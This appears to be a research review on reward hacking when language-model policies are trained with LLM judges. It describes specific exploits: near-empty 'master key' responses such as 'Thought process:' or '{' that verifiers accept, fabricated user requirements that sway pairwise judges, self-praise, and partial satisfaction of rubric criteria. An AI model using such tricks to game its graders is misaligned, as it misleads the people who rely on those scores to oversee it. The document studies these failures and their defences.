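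In policy training, the tradeoff between judge size and reasoning is less clear. Raychev and colleagues fitted a trend to their story-writing results in which doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The gain was less regular with reasoning. Moving from an 8-billion-parameter judge to a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the best policy's peak from 1507 to 1451 with reasoning judges, but raised it from 1549 to 1719 with answer-only judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to higher gold scores than a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Each group measured success with a gold judge that worked in the same mode, answer-only or reasoning, as the winning judges, so neither result establishes whether a developer should choose a larger judge or a longer chain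 of reasoning.

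## Pointwise scores, pairwise comparisons and reference answers

A judge's resistance to exploitation may also depend on its input. A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, like the 0-to-9 judges in most of Liu and colleagues' experiments. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. A reference-based judge compares a response with a fixed text, either a correct answer the response should match or a baseline it should beat.

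Each format gives the policy something different to exploit. The policy can inflate its score from a pointwise judge, for example by praising its own work, and once most responses score near the maximum, the judge can hardly tell them apart. With a pairwise judge, the policy can also win by making the other response look worse. If the judge compares responses with a correct reference answer, the policy can imitate that answer's wording or layout without its substance. Some of these judges even accept near-empty responses.

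### Ties at the top of the scale

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly score pairs of strong responses to 29 tasks. The responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which leaves little room to score a better response higher.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that this gets worse during training. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, so noise makes up more of the advantage. In one group of responses from training, the judge's scores varied about as much from run to run as between responses.

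Bunched scores can also magnify a consistent bias. In experiments on image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that pointwise rewards rose quickly while the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style. Of the two reward models in that analysis, the one whose scores varied less within a group led to reward hacking sooner.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Liu and colleagues reward each response with its win rate, the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. Suppose the policy writes four responses and the judge compares all six pairs:

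| Response | Beats | Win rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0 | −1.34 |

Every comparison has one winner, so the average win rate is always 0.5. The standard deviation here is 0.37, which gives the advantages in the last column.

Win rates don't saturate as responses improve, but they ignore how much better one response is than another. The advantages in the table would be the same whether A were excellent and D terrible or all four were nearly identical. If a pointwise judge gave all four a 9, the policy would learn nothing from this prompt, whereas a pairwise judge that must pick a winner would still rank them. If the responses differ only in how confident they sound, that ranking pushes the policy towards confidence as strongly as it would towards a large improvement in quality.

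Verdicts can also contradict one another. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 8 to 11% of samples. If B beats C, C beats D and D beats B in the example above, all three have a win rate of 0.33, so the judge has not ranked them. Wang and colleagues, who proposed Ranking-based Reward Construction, repeat each comparison and look for the ranking that agrees with the most votes.

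The order of the responses also affects a judge's decisions. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini usually chose whichever response came first on 21 of the 29 tasks. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time, while their own writing judge initially favoured the second. A policy can't choose where its response appears, so order effects mostly add noise to the reward rather than give the policy a way to raise it. Judging each pair in both orders reduces these effects. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does this and leaves tied responses out of training.

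Comparing every pair of responses takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues' pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training. Comparing only some pairs takes less, but *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a response's reward then depends on which responses it is compared with. That paper's reward model for images learns from pairs but scores images one at a time.

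### Invented requirements

Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges on verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge. On fixed pairs, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, while the answer-only judge agreed with it 90.0% of the time. They then used each judge to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy and tracked how that policy's responses compared with GPT-4o's.

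As with pointwise judges, the policy trained with the reasoning judge did well under the gold judge, while the policy trained with the answer-only judge showed severe reward hacking. On Arena-Hard-V2, the reasoning-judge policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, almost as high as OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%). The Llama policy trained with a pointwise reasoning judge had scored only 39.1% on the harder questions, but that judge had 4 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

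Again, the high scores came from an exploit. In one example, the user asks for a Python script that takes a screenshot of a video every ten seconds. The policy writes a script, then writes a fake version of the user's request that also requires the answer to have exactly two headings, contain the text "moviepy pillow", end with the word "done", and use exactly that script. The policy then gives an answer that meets these demands, declares it complete, and adds dozens of lines announcing the end of the file or conversation.

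GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, treated the invented demands as if the user had made them. It criticized o3-mini's baseline response for using different software libraries and for not ending with "done". It rated the policy's response "significantly better", although the policy's script probably wouldn't run because it calls a screenshot function that the MoviePy library doesn't have.

Inventing a requirement and then meeting it can help a response with a pointwise judge too, because the response looks unusually complete. In a pairwise comparison, the invented requirement also counts against the other response, which doesn't meet it because the user never asked for it. Training on win rates may encourage this tactic, since every response competes directly with others from the same policy.

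The benchmark instructed GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging the two responses, but this safeguard failed. Both responses were already in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's answer copied the policy's script and format. A judge that answered the question before seeing either response could not have copied them, although the fake request might still have misled it when it judged the responses.

### Fixed references and baselines

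Comparing each response with a single baseline avoids most of the extra comparisons, but a fixed baseline becomes too easy to beat as the policy improves. If each response has a 98% chance of beating it, all eight responses in a group will win about 85% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt.

Jia and colleagues considered using a strong response from an earlier round as the reference, but found that it quickly became outdated. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing a random opponent from the current group. They also skip a prompt if at least 13 of the 16 responses get the same verdict, partly because the policy might otherwise learn superficial patterns in an unusual reference.

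Wang and colleagues, by contrast, favour anchor responses from a fixed reference policy, because the standard then stays the same throughout training. Rewarding wins against eight anchors scored slightly higher than rewarding wins within the group, with 39.4 versus 38.7 on AlpacaEval2 and 58.1 versus 56.6 on WildBench. In the ArenaRL experiments, however, comparing responses with one anchor from the current policy led to an average score of 27.8% on travel planning, versus 32.9% for comparing every pair. The number of anchors may explain the disagreement, since it is hard to tell which of two responses is better when both beat a single anchor.

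*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) tested a reward that combined a baseline with a correct answer. The team trained a policy to predict what a computer environment would return after an agent's action, such as the text a terminal would display after a command. A judge saw the real output and two predictions, one from the policy and one from an earlier version of it, and chose the prediction closer to the real output. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge chose its prediction and 0 otherwise.

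The policy learned slowly with this reward. A single yes-or-no result carries little information, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. This instability suggests the reward depended partly on wording. A policy could exploit that by imitating the reference, though the Qwen Team did not report such imitation.

A "Turing test" reward, in which a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, barely worked. When a prediction was identical or nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for deciding which was real, so it often rejected excellent predictions.

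The Qwen Team had more success with a pointwise judge that scored predictions from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and overall quality. But the policy learned to praise itself inside its predictions, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

To counter this, some prompts came with a program that checked the prediction and returned 0 or 1, regardless of any self-praise. The Qwen Team combined the judge's score and this check in a 9:1 ratio, with both on a scale up to 25. If those are the weights within a single reward, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average rating from 3 to 4 adds 4.5. Self-praise could then more than make up for a failed check. The Qwen Team also told the judge to require exact matches where the output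 was predictable, and removed the policy's reasoning before judging. They report stable training with these measures, but no separate results for each, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

### Distracting features on fixed responses

Tripathi and colleagues tested how easily style distracts judges when they compare two responses and when they score each one separately. They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing one to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The rewrites reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. Larger judges were not clearly more resistant. In pairwise comparisons, the rewrites reversed an average of 38% of preferences for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge and 33% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

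In a second test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions, so a tie was the correct verdict. Pointwise scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2 to 7% of cases, even though their instructions allowed ties. When the worse response broke one or two of three instructions but sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

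These results favour pointwise judging, but they come from fixed responses and from judges that gave no reasoning. Some of the apparent robustness may also come from coarse scores. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges for recorded speech, found one judge whose scores did not change when a recording was louder. In direct comparisons, the same judge chose the louder version 59% of the time. A pointwise score can therefore hide a judge's preference. Training a policy on expected scores could still pass that preference on to it.

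### Results from training

Studies that trained policies have mostly favoured pairwise judging. The closest comparison comes from *MatrixReward* (2026), in which a judge compares responses on each rubric criterion and the results are combined into one reward. In one variant, the judge instead scored each response separately on each criterion, and the scores were combined in the same way. The table shows these results and ArenaRL's.

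| Study and measure | Before training | Pointwise reward | Pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MatrixReward*, average of four benchmarks | not given here | 57.9 | 63.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, travel planning | 16.4 | 16.4 | 41.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, writing | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

The ArenaRL comparison used the same judge models and rubrics for pointwise and pairwise rewards, but the pointwise judge saw only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also saw the policy's reasoning and tool use. The travel-planning evaluation took reasoning and tool use into account, so the large difference on that task may come partly from what each judge saw.

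*Pref-GRPO* also found that training image generators was more stable with win rates than with pointwise scores. This held even when the researchers calculated the win rates from pointwise scores, without showing the judge two images together, so at least some of the benefit comes from replacing scores with ranks. Ranks limit how much one extreme score can affect an update. In a group of eight, an outlier can have an advantage of 2.65 with ordinary scores, but at most 1.53 if the eight responses are ranked without ties.

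Better results in training do not show that pairwise judges are harder to exploit, because the evaluations are often pairwise too. AlpacaEval2 and the travel-planning test both use LLM judges to compare a response with a baseline. If such judges favour assertive writing, as Tripathi and colleagues found, a policy trained on pairwise verdicts could score higher just by sounding more assertive. Liu and colleagues used a separate gold judge in their pairwise runs, but the policy that scored well under it had learned to invent requirements.

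## Near-empty responses that judges accept as correct

A judge can accept near-empty responses as correct even when it has the correct answer and only has to check whether the response gives it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed in this way. Both models were from the Qwen2.5 family: the policy had 7 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter judge compared its responses with reference answers. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the policy's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the rest contained only a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

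### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues call such responses master keys, because the same few characters work on many questions. They tested ten of them: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks and two general ones. They gave each judge the question, the reference answer and one master key in place of a response. The correct verdict was always no, so the false-positive rate is the share of questions with a yes verdict.

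| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one key on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The general-purpose judges were told to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete, but Claude Sonnet 4 still accepted a blank space on 58% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, though it never did so on one of the general benchmarks. General-Verifier, a small model trained specifically to compare answers with references, rejected most keys almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the problems from AIME, a harder competition. A policy can therefore exploit a judge with a low average acceptance rate by finding a single key that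 usually works.

Larger judges sometimes accepted near-empty responses more often than smaller ones did. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, at 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response.

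To partly test this explanation, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 79% to 3% on MATH, but only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions. The explanation therefore fits mathematics better than general questions. On general questions, a judge also often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers match.

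### Reasoning at test time

Zhao and colleagues also had judges reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The table compares the average false-positive rates with this method to those of the same judges answering once, without reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, answer only | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning and voting | Qwen2.5-72B, answer only | Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
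| General questions (Multi-subject RLVR) | 9.0% | 34.6% | 51.4% | 5.3% |
| General questions (NaturalReasoning) | 15.2% | 23.9% | 62.3% | 34.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 12.8% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| High-school competitions (MATH) | 22.1% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Harder competitions (AIME) | 3.9% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 38.1% |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger judge on general questions but hurt the smaller one nearly everywhere. Voting alone can't explain why the smaller judge's error rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning also made its individual verdicts much less reliable. A wrong majority requires at least three wrong verdicts out of five, so at least 53% of the reasoned verdicts must have been wrong on average.

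These were ordinary chat models following an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length, and it accepted master keys less often on average than GPT-4o, but it still accepted one of them on 37% of the grade-school problems. In the planted-cue experiments, reasoning helped most in mathematics, where a judge can check a false claim by working out the answer, but a master key makes no claim to check. If the judge solves the problem anyway and its answer matches the reference, it may say yes without noticing that the response never gave an answer.

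### Training a judge to reject them

To train judges to reject near-empty responses, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 responses that a larger model had labelled correct or incorrect. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution and kept only its first sentence, typically a statement of what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences incorrect, added them to the original set and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the result. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten master keys.

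The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge had an average false-positive rate of 0.1%, and no key worked on more than 2.9% of any benchmark. It still agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did, so it had not become too strict. But most of the improvement seems to come from ordinary training in verification. A judge trained from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples averaged 1.1%, while the untrained model, which also had a different prompt, averaged 12.6%. Adding the fragments to the training data helped most on NaturalReasoning, where it cut the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

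The repair is also incomplete. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for other short strings that judges accept, and at least one of them fooled the repaired judge on 2 to 10% of the problems in each benchmark. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter judge to reject such strings and tested it in policy training on MATH. Five of ten training runs with the original judge collapsed into large numbers of wrong but accepted responses, most of them completely empty, while none of the ten runs with the fine-tuned judge did. The half-billion-parameter policy began giving empty answers without being taught to, and it gave far fewer of them with the fine-tuned judge, although Li and colleagues had trained that judge on other strings.

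### A better verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that making a judge more accurate on a fixed set of responses can make it a worse source of reward. They started with rule-based verifiers, programs that compare a final answer with the reference. The answers these programs accepted were almost always correct, but the programs also rejected about 14% of correct answers, such as 45° where the reference was π/4. The researchers had a small reasoning model recheck every rejected answer. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this second check averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the program alone.

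They then fine-tuned the small model on examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right verdict. Among answers that the program had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of policy training, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of random characters. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely better than with the program alone. The original model, which was less accurate, did not cause this failure.

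Reasoning can make this worse. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". The fine-tuned verifier interpreted this as a set containing the single number 0.3, which the policy never wrote. It then reasoned that such a set is equivalent to the number and accepted the response as correct.

Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers that give a verdict without reasoning first, because this leaves no reasoning for a response to misdirect. In their tests on 13 kinds of fake answer, xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter answer-only model trained for verification, accepted an average of 0.4%, while the fine-tuned reasoning verifier accepted 18.8%. In policy training, the reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. However, xVerify also differed from the reasoning verifier in size and training data, and the answer-only chat models that Zhao and colleagues tested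 were often easy to fool. Training in verification may therefore matter more here than whether the judge reasons.

The original model's success is harder to explain because it accepted near-empty symbols on 24% of the test problems, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find it.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

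A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine this with the judge's false-positive rate in a quantity called exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses showing the pattern × false-positive rate

The expected number of rewarded examples of an exploit at each step is the number of responses the policy writes, times the share that use the exploit, times the rate at which the judge accepts them. Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that makes up 2% of them, and that the judge accepts 60% of the time, produces about 3.1 rewarded examples per step. A pattern that makes up 0.5%, and that the judge accepts 90% of the time, produces about 1.2.

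- First pattern: 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1
- Second pattern: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2

An audit of the judge alone would identify the second pattern as the greater danger. Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the first.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns, including "{", "Thought process:", gibberish and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the policy. This varied how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

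They then trained the policy with GRPO in 36 main runs, using seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps. Exploitation began sooner at higher exposures, and the fitted trend implies an onset around step 90 for the first pattern in the example.

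The false-positive rate predicts whether a policy exploits a pattern at all nearly as well as exposure does. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, the false-positive rate ranks the exploited one higher 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. Exposure is most useful for predicting which of several flaws a policy will exploit first.

Exposure also helps explain Huang and colleagues' puzzling results. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. When each judge was used to train the same three versions of the policy on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs. It exploited the original model only in the run where the highest exposure exceeded 1.92. The original model also had weaknesses, but most of them earned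 reward too rarely for the policy to learn to exploit them.

In two smaller experiments, Lyu and colleagues tested predictions they had recorded before training. In six runs, they planted two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. One pattern was more frequent, and the judge accepted the other more often. The pattern with the higher exposure prevailed in all six. In another four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer might after discovering an exploit. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the exploit that had originally come first, another appeared with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

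A policy can switch from one exploit to another during training. In three of the four runs where the more frequent of two planted patterns took over first, the other had replaced it by step 300. In the example above, once most responses follow the first pattern, the average response has a 60% chance of acceptance. The second pattern has a 90% chance, so it can spread if the policy still produces it occasionally.

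Newer judges resist most of these patterns, but not all. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B, from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on only 3% of problems but "{" on 85%. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against it. They also found that leaving out the question is not a dependable defence. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems even when its prompt omitted the question and told it to reject nonsense.

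### Why hard problems matter

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's arithmetic may explain this difference.

Suppose the judge accepts one response in a group of eight, giving it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average is 1/8, so the accepted response lies 7/8 above it. The squared differences from the average add up to 7/8. Lyu and colleagues' training code divides this by seven, one less than the group size, which gives a variance of 1/8 and a standard deviation of 0.354. The advantage is therefore 0.875/0.354, or about 2.5. (Dividing by eight, as in the earlier examples, would give 2.65.)

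More generally, if the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses, each accepted one receives

advantage = √( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

With six acceptances out of eight, this falls to 0.54. Early in training, the judges the policy could exploit accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

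For training to reinforce an exploit, the exploit must also do better than the policy's ordinary responses. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time does much better than average on hard problems. On easy problems, where ordinary responses succeed 64% of the time, it does slightly worse, so training tends to remove it. Hard problems can teach a policy the most, but they also give exploits the largest advantage.

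The evidence comes from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of that policy, and planted patterns made up about a quarter of their fine-tuning examples. The experiments therefore show which available exploit prevails in training, not how a larger policy would come up with one. Zhao, Huang, Li and their colleagues reported unplanted failures, which show that policies can find such exploits by themselves, but none of those groups measured exposure beforehand.

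### Tasks without reference answers

The exposure calculation needs only a pattern's frequency and the reward it earns, so it doesn't require a reference answer. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the formula separating a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, ran an experiment that supports this for open-ended tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on general instructions and medical questions, and added a fixed bonus to a rubric judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, good wishes, self-praise and a set format.

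On the general instructions, the policy began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116, for the format at step 301, and for self-praise at step 478. It never exploited the bonus for good wishes on those instructions, or the bonus for the format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced those features too rarely to learn to exploit the bonus. Every feature earned the same bonus, so the differences must come from what the policy wrote rather than from the judge's scoring.

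Besides frequency, the association with response quality also mattered. In the first 60 steps, the particular words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, while self-praise was much less common in good responses. Rewarding good responses therefore spread the words and initially held back the self-praise. Rewarding good responses does not spread near-empty responses to mathematics problems, because they are never good answers.

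Exploits of reference-based judges that nobody planted also appear outside mathematics. *Gaia2*, a test of AI agents in simulated environments, used a verifier that relied on an LLM judge to check parts of an agent's actions. When the researchers trained an agent on the verifier's verdicts, the agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs until the judge accepted wrong actions. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that adding a general check on style stopped this, so a developer can sometimes block a whole class of strange outputs without listing each one.

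Easy problems gave protection against exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, but they may not when scores are graded. Suppose seven responses to a request for advice each score 6 out of 9 and an eighth scores 9 by deceiving the judge. The eighth response's advantage is about 2.5, the same as for a single success among seven failures. Even on easy requests, an exploit only has to score higher than the policy's honest answers, which is possible until those answers reach the top of the scale.

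A graded score can also reward partial versions of an exploit. A policy might first add a sentence defending its answer, then a longer defence, and finally an invented rule like the ones Liu and colleagues found. Each version could score slightly higher than the last, even if the starting policy never wrote anything like the final one. An audit before training would then give the final version an exposure of zero, so developers would need to repeat the audit during training. They would also need to read a sample of high-scoring responses, because exposure can be calculated only for patterns that someone has already noticed.

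## How policies satisfy rubrics without improving their answers

Policies trained on rubrics can also raise their reward with long, fluent answers, whose flaws are harder to see than those of a one-character answer. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. The verifier can credit a response for criteria it doesn't meet. Or the verifier can apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important, so a worse answer gets a higher score.

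Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to separate these causes. To find verifier errors, they had their panel of three frontier judges grade the same responses with the same rubrics as the training verifier. Any credit that the verifier gave and the panel did not came from how the verifier applied the rubric. To find gaps in the rubrics, they had the panel choose the better of two responses, once with the rubric and once without it.

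### Verifiers that misapply the rubric

The policy in the main runs was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on medical or science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier and another used gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge from Liu and colleagues' experiments. On medical responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%. In science, GPT-4o-mini agreed on only 76%, mostly because it wrongly marked 20% of the criteria as met.

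A rising reward can't show how much of a policy's progress comes from such errors, since the policy may also be improving. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the policy has just started to satisfy, according to the training verifier. They compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart and calculate

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

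Suppose the verifier credits four criteria that it didn't credit 25 steps earlier, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2. If all three panel judges reject the criterion with weight 3 and one of the criteria with weight 2, the rate is (3 + 2)/12, or 42%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of new credit that went to criteria no panel judge considered met rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21% in medicine and between 19 and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Making the policy larger didn't help. In medicine, the share under GPT-4o-mini also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

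The rate is hard to interpret because a verifier that grades borderline criteria inconsistently will newly credit some of them at every checkpoint, even if the policy isn't exploiting anything. The rate can also rise when the policy runs out of real improvements, because mistakes then make up a larger share of the new credits. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench graded by GPT-4.1. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b peaked at 0.319 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

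*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini and a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the score from the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues partly blame generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many prompts. A policy can earn credit for these criteria on all of those prompts by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, regardless of what the summary contains.

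### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training verifier newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The errors fell into three types, each with two subtypes. The criteria and responses in this table are invented.

| Verifier's error | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that gets credit |
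|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36% | "Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen and explains that it can raise blood pressure" | "Stop taking ibuprofen and ask your pharmacist about alternatives." |
| Treats an implied statement as explicit | 35% | "States that eczema is not contagious" | "Eczema involves an overactive immune system, so you can go to work as usual." |
| Matches the topic instead of the exact claim | 29% | "Says to take the antibiotic for seven days" | "Make sure you finish the full course of antibiotics." |

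The first response gives the instruction but not the reason. A reader could infer from the second that eczema doesn't spread, but the response doesn't state it. The third is about how long to take the antibiotic but doesn't mention seven days.

The grading instructions already told the verifiers to reject a criterion if the answer missed any part of it, and to explain each verdict before giving it. Even so, the verifiers' most common error was accepting compound criteria that were only partly met. Explicit criteria and written explanations are therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. Grading each criterion in a separate call may not help much either, since it changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points in another test.

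GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers and barely changed during training. A policy can benefit from these mistakes without finding a strange exploit, just by writing more text that comes close to meeting a criterion.

### Biases planted in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to see how a policy finds any one of them. Wang and colleagues therefore planted one known bias at a time, rewarding self-praise, good wishes, particular words or a set format. In their setup, the Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL (CHERRL), a second judge checks for the chosen feature and, if it finds it, adds 0.5 to a rubric score that runs from 0 to 1. They also track the rubric score without this bonus as a clean measure of quality.

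They date the start of exploitation to the step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature pass set thresholds. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
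| General instructions | Set format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Medical questions | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to appear in good responses, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5. It is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the same odds for the other responses. For example, if 10% of the other responses contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of the good ones do.

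Within each task, exploitation began later for features with lower odds ratios. This fits the simplified model of training described earlier, in which a bias grows more slowly if it is correlated with worse responses. But there were only six runs, and the pattern doesn't hold perfectly across tasks. The policy exploited the bonus for particular words sooner on medical questions, even though the odds ratio was lower there.

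After that, exploits seem to spread faster the more easily the policy can produce them. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, good wishes and self-praise, but only 66% for the format. In training, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The other features spread much faster.

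The exploits also damaged the policies' abilities. The next table shows scores on IFBench, which tests instruction following, for the policies trained on general instructions, and scores on HealthBench for those trained on medical questions.

| Policy | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
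| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for set format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Bonus for good wishes | not exploited | 43.2 |

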